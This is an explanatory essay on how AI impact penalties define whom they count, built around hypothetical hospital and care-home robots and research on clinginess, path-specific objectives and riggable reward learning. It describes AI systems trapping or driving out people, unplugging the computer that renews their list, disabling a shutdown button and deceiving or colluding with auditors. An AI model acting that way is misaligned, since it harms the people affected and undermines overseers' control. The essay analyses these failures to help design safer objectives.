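If the hospital keeps the list open, somebody has to decide who joins it. An admissions desk that the robot can't influence would be a sensible choice, but parties other than the robot may also have reasons to add names. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Wei Dai (2010) imagines a villain exploiting coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a powerful AI system should do what humanity would want if people were better informed, giving everyone equal weight. The villain scans his own brain and plans to make a trillion copies, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He gives each copy one unique experience, in case identical copies don't count separately. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but they are similar enough that he can compress and store all trillion.

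The same trick would defeat an average penalty. If three people have harms of 2, 3 and 10, adding 97 unharmed copies of one of them lowers the average from 5 to 0.15. A sum isn't affected by unharmed copies, but it still grows with each harmed one. A software agent with a thousand copies, each delayed by one second, would add more to the sum than a patient whom the robot kept waiting for 15 minutes.

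One reader of the post suggested closing the list at an earlier date, before anybody had thought of manipulating it. Another asked how far back to go, since a list from 2000 favours the groups that grew fastest during the twentieth century. A third wanted to ignore deliberate changes in numbers, and was told that nobody was proposing to add the descendants the Carthaginians would have had if Rome hadn't destroyed them. The choice of date matters more the longer the system runs. For a robot that works on one ward for a week, last week's admissions register would be enough.

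### Renewing the list

A hospital could also draw up a new list at regular intervals. Wei Dai had described a problem with this earlier in 2010, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. An AI system that added up the satisfaction of everyone who ever exists might kill everyone now alive and create new people who were easier to satisfy, or it might persuade us to be happy with things as they are. Counting only the people alive at the time of each decision would avoid this, but the objective would then change with every birth and death. A system that could modify itself would freeze the list, because counting today's people forever would best serve its present objective. Wei Dai doubted that a utilitarian would want the people alive at one arbitrary moment to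 shape the whole future.

The first part of the argument mostly fails for an impact penalty. Suppose that killing ten people counts as a loss of 100 each, or 1,000 in all. In a sum of satisfaction, 1,001 new people with one unit each would outweigh that loss. But if the penalty sums harms and the dead stay on the list, it stays at 1,000 however many contented people the system creates, because a new person's harm can't be less than zero. If the penalty averages harms instead, adding unharmed people lowers it.

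A fixed list of names wouldn't stop a robot from lowering its penalty through persuasion. If harm depends on how much people mind waiting, the robot could make patients resigned to long waits. To prevent this, the designer would also have to fix each person's preferences as they were when the list closed, but the penalty would then be wrong about anyone who had since changed their mind for good reasons.

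The time inconsistency also occurs with a fixed list. Suppose the robot's list on Monday includes Ann but not Cal, and the hospital will replace it on Tuesday with one that includes Cal but not Ann. Tuesday's delivery has to delay either Ann by 10 seconds or Cal by 30.

| | Penalty for delaying Ann | Penalty for delaying Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's list | 10 | 0 |
| Tuesday's list | 0 | 30 |

A robot that plans on Monday with Monday's list prefers to delay Cal, but it predicts that it will delay Ann once the new list arrives. Scored with Monday's list, it gains 10 points if it prevents the renewal, for example by unplugging the computer that sends the list.

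A commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that only a badly programmed system would do this. An objective that changes over time is a different function from one frozen at its first value, so a system that follows the changing objective gains nothing by freezing it. That is correct for a robot that scores each day by that day's list, but such a robot gains by influencing who will be on Tuesday's list. If it can get Cal sent to another hospital before the renewal, it can then take the quicker route without penalty. The designer therefore has to choose between a robot that resists new lists and one that manipulates them.

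Keeping Ann on the list when Cal joins doesn't make the robot's preferences consistent. On Monday it would still prefer to delay Cal (a penalty of 0, against 10 for delaying Ann), and on Tuesday it would prefer to delay Ann (10, against 30 for delaying Cal). Its preferences match only if Monday's penalty already covers the people who will join on Tuesday, which is practical for booked admissions but hard for births or emergencies.

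Wei Dai mentions a more radical solution, the economist Robin Hanson's idea of taking everyone's preferences into account, including those of people who might never exist. A commenter pointed out that giving equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences would achieve nothing, because each set has an exact opposite and the two cancel. In an impact penalty they don't cancel, because the penalty counts losses and ignores gains. If a change costs one possible person d and gives their opposite d, the pair adds

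max(0, d) + max(0, −d) = |d|

If the penalty covered all possible people, every change would raise it, whether the change was good or bad. It would be an ordinary side-effect penalty again, giving no special weight to the people who actually exist.

### When a departure charge traps people

A departure charge gives a robot a reason to keep people from leaving. For example, suppose a robot will work in a care home for another 20 days and loses 100 points if a resident leaves. One resident wants to move in with her daughter. The robot can let her go, or it can block the lift whenever she tries to move her things. The penalty for making her stay is 2 points a day, so the robot loses 40 points if it blocks her for all 20 days and 100 if it lets her go.

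| | Harm recorded | Departure charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves out | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The robot keeps her there | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The robot saves 60 points by trapping her, even if it did nothing to make her want to leave. Lowering the charge to 40 would remove this incentive. But suppose the robot's noise will cause another resident 50 points of harm over the same 20 days, and he wants to stay. Any charge below 50 gives the robot a reason to drive him out, so no single charge protects both residents. The designer could set a different charge for each person, but would need to know who wanted to leave and how badly.

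The researcher Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation, calls the general problem "clinginess". If a penalty covers changes that other people make, the agent has a reason to prevent those changes. The sushi agent that took a customer's dish off the belt was clingy, and so were the SafeLife agents that destroyed the sources of new patterns.

Trained agents have learned to restrain others when doing so helped the agents. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in a small grid world with a bystander. They measured the bystander's empowerment (roughly, how much its actions affect where it ends up) and compared it with the level when the assistant acted at random. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped with it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 58 of 100 random layouts. When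 the assistants could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, they reduced it in 96 of 100. In the worst layout, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby.

A second group of assistants, which tried to increase the user's empowerment, did this damage in only 27 of 100 layouts when they could freeze the bystander. The researchers suggest that these assistants already expected the bystander to move at random, so they gained less by stopping it. None of the assistants faced a departure charge. An agent may therefore learn to confine people if doing so increases its reward, and whether it does depends on details of the objective that have nothing to do with the bystander.

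The usual reply to clinginess is to penalize the agent only for departures it causes, which excludes the visitor who was going home at three o'clock anyway. The robot then loses no points when the resident moves and still loses 40 for trapping her, so it lets her go. But if the software estimates a 50% chance that she would have left anyway and reduces the penalty in proportion, the robot loses 50 points when she goes and does better by trapping her. With these numbers, the robot lets her go only if the software is more than 60% sure that she would have left anyway.

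The reply also depends on what the robot's behaviour is compared with. In one of Yang and colleagues' layouts, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because the user never needed that corner. A penalty measured against inaction would not count this, since the box would have stayed there anyway. If the care home robot operates the front door, it can also trap the resident by doing nothing. To penalize that, the designer would have to compare its behaviour with normal service, in which the door opens when a resident asks.

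The penalty also depends on what counts as causing a departure. The robot could vacuum outside a resident's room every night until he decided to move out. If the penalty excuses departures that people choose for themselves, the robot isn't penalized for this. If it instead covers every departure that would not have happened without the robot, it also penalizes the robot for telling him about a flat he ends up loving. Turner ran into the same trade-off when he tried to hold an agent responsible only for its own effects. Excusing other people's reactions lets the agent work through them, but penalizing it for those reactions makes it clingy, because it then has a reason to prevent them. To penalize the vacuuming but not the tip about the flat, a designer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

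The least arbitrary solution is to drop the charge and measure how people fare after they leave, but the software would then have to keep monitoring them.

### What it costs to follow people

Calculating a penalty that follows people requires information about who they are, where they go, how well they are doing and how they would have been doing otherwise. For a hospital, that could mean collecting data on former visitors for months to penalize a delivery robot correctly. Many people would object to being tracked, and the penalty leaves out that harm. If the tracking bothers 1,000 visitors by 0.1 units each, it does 100 units of harm and must prevent at least that much to be worthwhile. A robot that merely delays people in corridors may not do that much harm.

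Letting people opt out reopens the original loophole. If those who opt out leave the counted set, the robot can harm them without penalty, and it gains by making the tracking unpleasant enough that more people opt out. If opting out counts as a departure and raises the penalty, the robot has a reason to keep people from opting out.

A hospital could reduce the intrusion by following a random 5% of visitors and multiplying the harm it finds by 20. If the penalty is a sum of harms, its expected value stays the same, while the harm from tracking falls from 100 units to 5. The robot must not be able to tell who is in the sample, and the people who agree to take part must resemble those who refuse. Sampling works much less well for a worst-case penalty, because the sample would miss the worst-off person 95% of the time.

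Some objectives need less personal data than others. Heitzig and Potham's AI system considers a wide range of goals that people might have, so it doesn't need a record of what each individual wants. It would still need to model what each person could do in their situation. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that counted a bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. They warn that with several bystanders, this approach needs "potentially unrealistic assumptions" about how well the assistant knows each one's possible actions.

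### Copies, mergers and restarts

Even perfect tracking doesn't settle questions of identity when the affected agents are software. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman considers programs that emulate human brains closely enough to do human work. People could copy these programs cheaply, and the copies would then diverge. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A penalty that listed each member separately would count such a sacrifice as a serious harm, even if the copy had agreed to it.

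A simpler case is a scheduling program that shares the hospital's network with the delivery robot. If the program is on the list, the designer has to decide whether its entry covers one running copy or all copies.

| Event | One entry per running program | One entry per family of copies |
|---|---|---|
| The program restarts from last night's backup | The robot pays a departure charge, and the restored program is unlisted | No charge, although the program has lost a day's work |
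| The program splits into ten | Nine copies have no protection | Each copy has a tenth of the weight |
| Two copies merge | The robot pays a departure charge | No charge, whatever the merger erased |

A list with one entry per running program gives the robot a reason to block routine restarts, while a list with one entry per family lets it crash the program without penalty. Sharing a fixed weight among the copies defeats Wei Dai's villain, whose trillion copies would together have one person's weight. But it gives the acting agent a new way to lower its penalty. If the robot can copy the program nine times before harming one of the ten, a harm of 10 adds only 1 to the penalty.

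One reader of *Hacking the CEV* concluded that any ethical theory that depends on counting individuals "appears doomed", since people may split and merge all the time in the future. Another replied that some moral questions would remain, such as whether someone may force you to merge with your own copy. Armstrong describes a related difficulty in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He calls it "very tricky" to identify in advance what counts as a subagent, a helper that an agent builds.

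A designer can avoid most of this by measuring what a program loses instead of asking whether it survived. A restart would then count as a day's lost work, whether or not the restored program is "the same". For today's scheduling software, it may be enough to list only the patients. If the robot crashes the scheduler and patients miss their appointments, the penalty includes the harm to them. But listing only patients leaves software unprotected if it has interests of its own.

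### Objectives built from human power

An AI system could instead try to preserve people's power to get what they want. This objective doesn't need a list of particular harms, but it has to combine many people's power into one number, and that number can change when somebody dies, leaves or arrives.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give their AI system a reward at each step of

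U(s) = −( Σ Xₕ(s)^(−ξ) )^η

where Xₕ is the effective number of goals that person h could attain. Each goal counts according to the probability that h would achieve it, raised to a power greater than 1 (usually 2), so reliable options count for more than long shots. As before, ξ protects people with little power, while an η above 1 discourages the system from trading power now for power later. Their 2026 formula, P, expresses power in bits, with Iₕ = log₂ Xₕ, but its inner sum has the same form.

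The 2026 paper derives this form from a list of axioms. Under one, anonymity, P depends only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. Under another, if a person has the same power in two states, the level of that power can't affect which state ranks higher. The axiom that makes a missing person score as well as an all-powerful one also implies that adding anyone with less than infinite power lowers P, though the paper doesn't include this conclusion.

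The table shows what one person adds to the 2025 reward at each step when ξ and η are both 1.

| The person's situation | Xₕ | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Can attain any of 100 goals | 100 | −0.01 |
| Has one free choice between two goals | 2 | −0.5 |
| Is in a permanent coma | 1 | −1 |
| Is no longer in the set (hypothetical) | none | 0 |

The coma figure comes from an example in the 2025 paper, where the only goal a person in a coma can attain is staying alive. Neither paper specifies how much power a dead person has. If the dead stay in the set and score about the same as someone in a coma, death counts as a near-total loss of power, which seems right. If the software drops them from the set, the reward rises with every death, as it does with any other removal.

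Arrivals have the opposite effect. A newcomer who can attain 100 goals lowers the reward by 0.01 per step, or by 1 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. A system that updated the set as people came and went would therefore count every birth as a loss, however good the child's prospects. Anonymity also brings back Wei Dai's worry about replacement, because replacing a weak person with a powerful one would raise the score.

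In the coma example, the system can give a person a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If she has 100 attainable goals and the discount factor is 0.99, the system hands over the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that caution. But if the system's model covered only one town, someone who moved away might look much like someone in a coma, and the same calculation would make the system keep people confined by refusing to open the gate.

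Both papers similarly predict that the system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because they could never get its help back. By the same reasoning, it would be more willing to let a resident go out for the afternoon than move away.

An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a variant that combines each person's power over their lifetime before combining people. Like a fixed list, it keeps track of individuals. Each person has their own discount factor, which could depend on their life expectancy, according to the paper. If the system kept updating that factor, it could gain by shortening a powerless person's life. With the parameters set to 1, such a person adds 100 to the total that the system tries to keep low if their factor is 0.99, but only 10 if it is 0.9. Fixing everyone's factor at the start would remove this incentive.

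Yang and colleagues' joint objective adds the user's empowerment to the bystander's, giving both equal weight. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to favour.

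Empowerment is never negative, so this sum has the opposite bias to Heitzig and Potham's formula. Adding someone can never lower it, and losing someone can never raise it, so the assistant has a reason to bring people in and keep them there. A person who has left the count scores zero, the same as someone the assistant has permanently frozen in place.

A sum of harms avoids both biases, because an unharmed newcomer adds nothing to it. A designer could make a power objective equally neutral by subtracting the power each person had when they joined the list. That would work for a hospital visitor, who had a full set of options before she came in. But a newborn starts with almost no power, so the system could keep the child from ever gaining more and still record no loss.

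## Can the incentive to change who counts be removed instead of priced?

In the care home, no single departure penalty could keep the robot from trapping one resident and also keep it from driving out another. A designer who doesn't want to set a separate penalty for each person can try to build an objective under which the robot gains nothing by changing who counts.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when an agent can gain by changing something. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Some nodes stand for the agent's decisions, some for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximize), and the rest for other variables. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox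 and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and has to decide whether to turn on his sprinkler. He would like to control the weather too, but no arrow runs from the sprinkler to the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it.

Four chains matter for the delivery robot:

- driving → where people are → counted set → penalty
- driving → where people are → free corridor → parcels delivered
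- driving → delays → penalty
- driving → parcels delivered

The robot can gain in two ways by removing people from the corridor. Its penalty falls because fewer people are counted, and it saves time because the corridor is empty. A departure charge leaves both gains in place and adds a penalty that depends on where people are, which has to be large enough to outweigh both gains. A fixed list removes the first gain because the counted set no longer depends on where people are, but the robot still saves time by emptying the corridor.

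A diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible. The incentive requires a chain in the diagram, and whether a chain creates it depends on the numbers. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a causal graph and works out what an agent has an incentive to do. A trained agent may do something else, as Metoyer's button-pressing agents did.

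### Scoring actions as if people had stayed

A robot's driving affects where people are, and a designer can't remove that effect from the world. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead deletes the arrow representing it from the model that scores the agent's actions. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) had formalized a simpler version, in which an agent might maximize its reward while ignoring its effect on the program that calculates the reward. The 2022 paper extended the idea to sequences of decisions.

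The designer first marks a variable that the agent shouldn't steer, which here is where people are. The next step is to choose a reference policy, such as always waiting for people to pass, and to predict where everyone would be if the robot followed it. For each action a, the software then calculates

score(a) = U(a, Z_ref)

where U is the total reward and Z_ref is where people would be under the reference policy. Ordinary training uses U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is where they would be after action a. In the path-specific version, the action has all its usual effects on parcels and delays, except those that come from moving people. Z_ref must not depend on a, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

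Suppose the robot earns up to 16 points for a delivery, less if it is late, and loses 1 point for each second of recorded delay. If it drives down the middle of the corridor, the three visitors there take the stairs, which delays them by 30 seconds in total, but the penalty doesn't count this delay. If they had stayed, the robot would have got stuck behind them, earned only 6 points for the late delivery and delayed them by 15 seconds.

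| What the robot does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for people to pass | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Drives down the middle | 16 − 0 = 16 | 6 − 15 = −9 |

The ordinary objective makes the robot drive the visitors out, and the path-specific objective makes it wait. A fixed list that recorded the delay on the stairs would also make it wait, because driving the visitors out would score 16 − 30 = −14. But if the stairs delayed them by only 5 seconds, the robot would drive them out under the fixed list, because doing so would score 11. Under the path-specific objective it would still wait, because it gets no credit for the empty corridor.

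Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation with a similar choice. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10, but only if the person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path.

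The researchers then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After such an accident it took the short path, because its calculations now held the person's position at "in the river". The researchers consider this flexibility useful in many cases. With a delivery robot, a visitor driven out by accident would stop mattering from the next decision onward, much as the trapped patient became part of the stepwise baseline. The designer could instead hold people where they would have been if the robot had followed the reference policy since the start of its shift, but the modeled corridor would then increasingly differ from the real one.

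A cruder approach is to stop the agent from optimizing for future rewards. *MONA* (2025) describes agents that optimize one step at a time, using an overseer's approval in place of long-term consequences. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the state its action immediately produces but not on later states, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. A delivery robot trained this way would gain nothing from the smaller penalties an empty corridor would bring later. It would still gain if a visitor dropped off the list in the same step, or if the overseer liked fast deliveries enough to approve of clearing the corridor.

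### Predicting where people would have been

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the held value. They think the best is to simulate a trustworthy reference policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, such as the hospital's normal foot traffic at each hour. The simplest option is to assume that nothing changes. This works over short periods, but over longer ones the model would still place a visitor in the corridor after she had gone home.

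Any of these can be wrong, and over more than one step, no experiment can check the resulting scores without further assumptions. The scores depend on how the same visitors would have behaved in two different worlds. Although a simulator can produce both worlds by running the same moment twice, only one of them happens in a real setting such as a hospital.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues estimated such effects from users' behaviour, given a model of how users choose what to click. They used the estimates to penalize a recommender for the changes in taste it was likely to cause. Penalized systems stayed significantly closer to the changes the researchers had defined as safe. A hospital that wanted to do either would need a similar model of how visitors decide where to walk.

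The agent's predictions can also make the method fail. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, give the example of a mobile game whose software chooses a new player's first opponent. A player who loses to an opponent with an expensive mace decides that maces are better than swords and buys one. To stop this manipulation, the designer has the software predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. But the player has also learned how to use a mace. The software never sees a player who has learned about maces and kept the old opinion, so it may attribute the purchase to the new knowledge. Holding the opinion constant then doesn't change the prediction, and the software keeps choosing opponents with maces.

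The robot could make the same mistake if its model predicted delays from the noise in the corridor. Noise falls when people leave, so in everything the robot has seen, the noise predicts delays as well as the presence of people does. If the software treats the people as still present but lets the noise fall, the model predicts almost no delay, and the robot again scores well by driving people out. The designer would have to hold the noise constant too, along with anything else that reveals whether people are there.

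These diagrams also leave out how people adapt. For example, visitors who learn that the robot never gives way may take the stairs before it arrives. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that causal influence diagrams describe a single agent and assume that other agents' decisions don't affect its utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that policies adapt to one another. They describe a common training method in which one part of a system chooses actions and another part grades them. Although no causal chain runs from the choosing part through the state of the world to its grades, the choosing part still behaves as if it were trying to control that state, because the grading part learns to predict the real reward.

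### Learning who counts without steering the answer

Some systems learn their objective as they go. For example, a hospital might leave open whether its robot's penalty covers cleaning contractors and let the robot find out by asking staff. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that keep an agent from steering this kind of learning.

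Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1, but only if the parent recommends that career. If the mother always recommends banking and the father always recommends medicine, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is riggable, because the child's behaviour changes which objective the child should expect to learn. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if, as in this case, the objective depends only on facts about the environment.

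An unriggable process satisfies a weaker condition, which is that the agent's policy doesn't affect the expected objective. Suppose a penalty sums the harms and pᵢ is the probability that the process finally gives to person i being on the list. The expected penalty is then the sum of pᵢ · hᵢ, so the process is unriggable if, from every point onward,

E[pᵢ | π] is the same for every policy π

and this holds for every person i. A list built from sensors fails immediately, because the robot can reduce pᵢ from 1 to 0 by driving person i out of range. A worst-case penalty doesn't add up person by person, so the designer would need the probability of every possible list to stay the same.

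This weaker condition isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it goes to the other colour. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one rewarded, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now score by losing on purpose. Similarly, suppose a draw sends the robot to ward A or ward B, and the penalty covers the patients on that ward's list. If the robot can swap the two lists before the draw, every patient still has a 50% chance of being counted, but the penalty never covers the patients in the ward where the robot works.

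A riggable process can also reward an agent for not asking what its goal should be. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the career example in a small grid world, where an agent that asked nobody assigned each career a 50% chance of being correct. When both parents would have recommended medicine, the agent learned to avoid them and go straight for the banker's money. It expected a score of 4.9, but its true score was −0.1. A robot whose software gave unidentified people half weight would have a similar reason to avoid a reception desk that might identify them.

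The researchers make any such process uninfluenceable by using the answer it would have given if the agent had followed some default policy. They explain this with an envelope that contains the agent's objective. The agent can't influence the contents if somebody sealed the envelope an hour ago, but it can write its own objective if somebody will fill the envelope in an hour's time. It can't influence what that person would have written then if the agent had never been switched on.

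A fixed list drawn up before the robot's shift is like the sealed envelope. The third version would be the list the reception desk would have compiled by the end of the day if the robot had stayed off. It would include new arrivals, whom the fixed list misses, and the robot couldn't shorten it by scaring visitors away at the door. But the software would have to estimate who would have come.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". A hospital that lets staff correct the list during a shift therefore gives the robot a reason to influence the staff. A list the robot can't influence would settle who counts, but the robot could still gain by emptying the corridor to work faster, or by interfering with how the software measures harm to the people on the list.

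### Removal as a by-product

Removing an agent's incentive to drive people away doesn't give it a reason to keep them. Suppose the robot has a buzzer. If the visitors stayed in the corridor, the buzzer would get them to step aside, and the robot would earn 13 points with only 2 seconds of delay. The path-specific score assumes they stay, so the buzzer scores 11 against 7 for waiting, and the robot uses it. In reality the visitors can't stand the noise and take the stairs, which delays them by 30 seconds but doesn't change the robot's score.

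Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, formalizes this remaining problem as an impact incentive, which exists if every optimal policy makes a variable turn out differently than it would under a baseline policy. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from the decision to the utility, even along separate chains. Ignoring the chain from people's locations to the reward leaves both connections in place, because the robot still affects where people are and still affects its reward in other ways.

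The method is safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. A visitor's choice of route is probably much less stable, because a noisy machine can change it by accident.

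"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" tests the method in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, where showing users an article makes them more interested in similar ones. All three ways of setting the held value slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping also slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it. Path-specific objectives didn't stop the drift, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

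The researchers held users' interests constant but let the recommender benefit from changes in how often each type of user visited, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. As they intended, the audience shifted about as fast as before. The experiment therefore protected users' interests but not the makeup of the audience, which is the part that resembles a counted set. The same method could hold the audience constant instead, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

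The robot's indifference solves the problem in the care home. If one resident would move in with her daughter on Tuesday under the reference policy, the model has her leaving on Tuesday whatever the robot does, so the robot gains nothing by blocking the lift. The other resident stays in the model for all 20 days, so the robot's noise counts against it even if he moves out. The robot therefore has no reason to drive him out, and the designer doesn't need to know how badly either resident wants to leave. But the robot also gets no credit for helping a visitor by telling her that the lift is working again.

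In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". They warn that combining the two would bring back some of the bad incentives. For example, if the designer added a penalty for departures to account for visitors whom the buzzer drives out, the reward would again depend on where people are, and the robot would have a reason to keep them from leaving.

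### Prohibitions and lists kept by others

A designer could also forbid the robot to displace people, or give somebody else control of the list. Each approach depends on different information.

| Approach | What the designer needs to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Where people would have been under the reference policy | The robot displaces people as a by-product |
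| Fixed list | Who was there at the start and what happened to them | The robot harms newcomers, or gains more from an empty corridor than it loses |
| Prohibition | Which actions will displace someone | The rule misses some ways of doing it, or forbids harmless ones |
| List kept and audited by others | Who was affected and how they fared, from sources the robot can't influence | The robot misleads the auditor |

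A prohibition works like a departure charge so large that no number of parcels could outweigh it. Unlike a path-specific objective, it can rule out the buzzer if the software predicts that the noise will drive people away. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simple penalty of 11 points for pushing the person would have been enough in the ice-cream simulation, because there was only one way to move them. In a hospital, the designer would have to decide whether someone stepping aside counts as displacement, and whether the robot may tell a visitor about the lift.

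A prohibition also can't require certainty that no one will be displaced, since almost any trip might drive somebody away. Suppose the rule forbids trips with more than a 1% chance of displacing someone. A robot that makes 200 trips a day, each with a 0.9% chance, obeys the rule and still displaces nearly two people a day on average. If the robot gains from an empty corridor, it also has a reason to favour the permitted trips most likely to drive people away.

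A prohibition and a path-specific objective would work well together here. The prohibition limits which actions the robot may consider, and the objective gives it no reason to look for gaps in the rule. If the rule only removes options and adds no penalty, it gives the robot no new reason to control where people are. The rule would then have to catch accidents, which should be easier than catching whatever a reward-seeking agent finds by trial and error. This argument is based on the structure of the two methods, though, and a trained agent might behave differently.

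Giving someone else control of the list involves two jobs, recording who counts and finding out how much they were harmed. An admissions desk can record who is in the building before the robot meets them, so the robot can't influence that record. But the record of harm has to depend on what the robot did, or it would be useless. The robot's behaviour therefore always affects its penalty through this record, which gives it an incentive to control the record, for example by taking more care around people who are likely to be interviewed.

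Ward and colleagues find the same problem when people use a second AI system to help them supervise the first. The second system can point out attempts at deception, but this gives the first an incentive to deceive it too, and the two might collude. An auditor of the robot's list would face less deception and collusion if the interview results never affected the robot's reward and the hospital used them only to decide whether to keep the robot. But if the hospital tested many robots and kept those with the best interviews, it would again be selecting for whatever produces good interviews, including misleading the people who give them.
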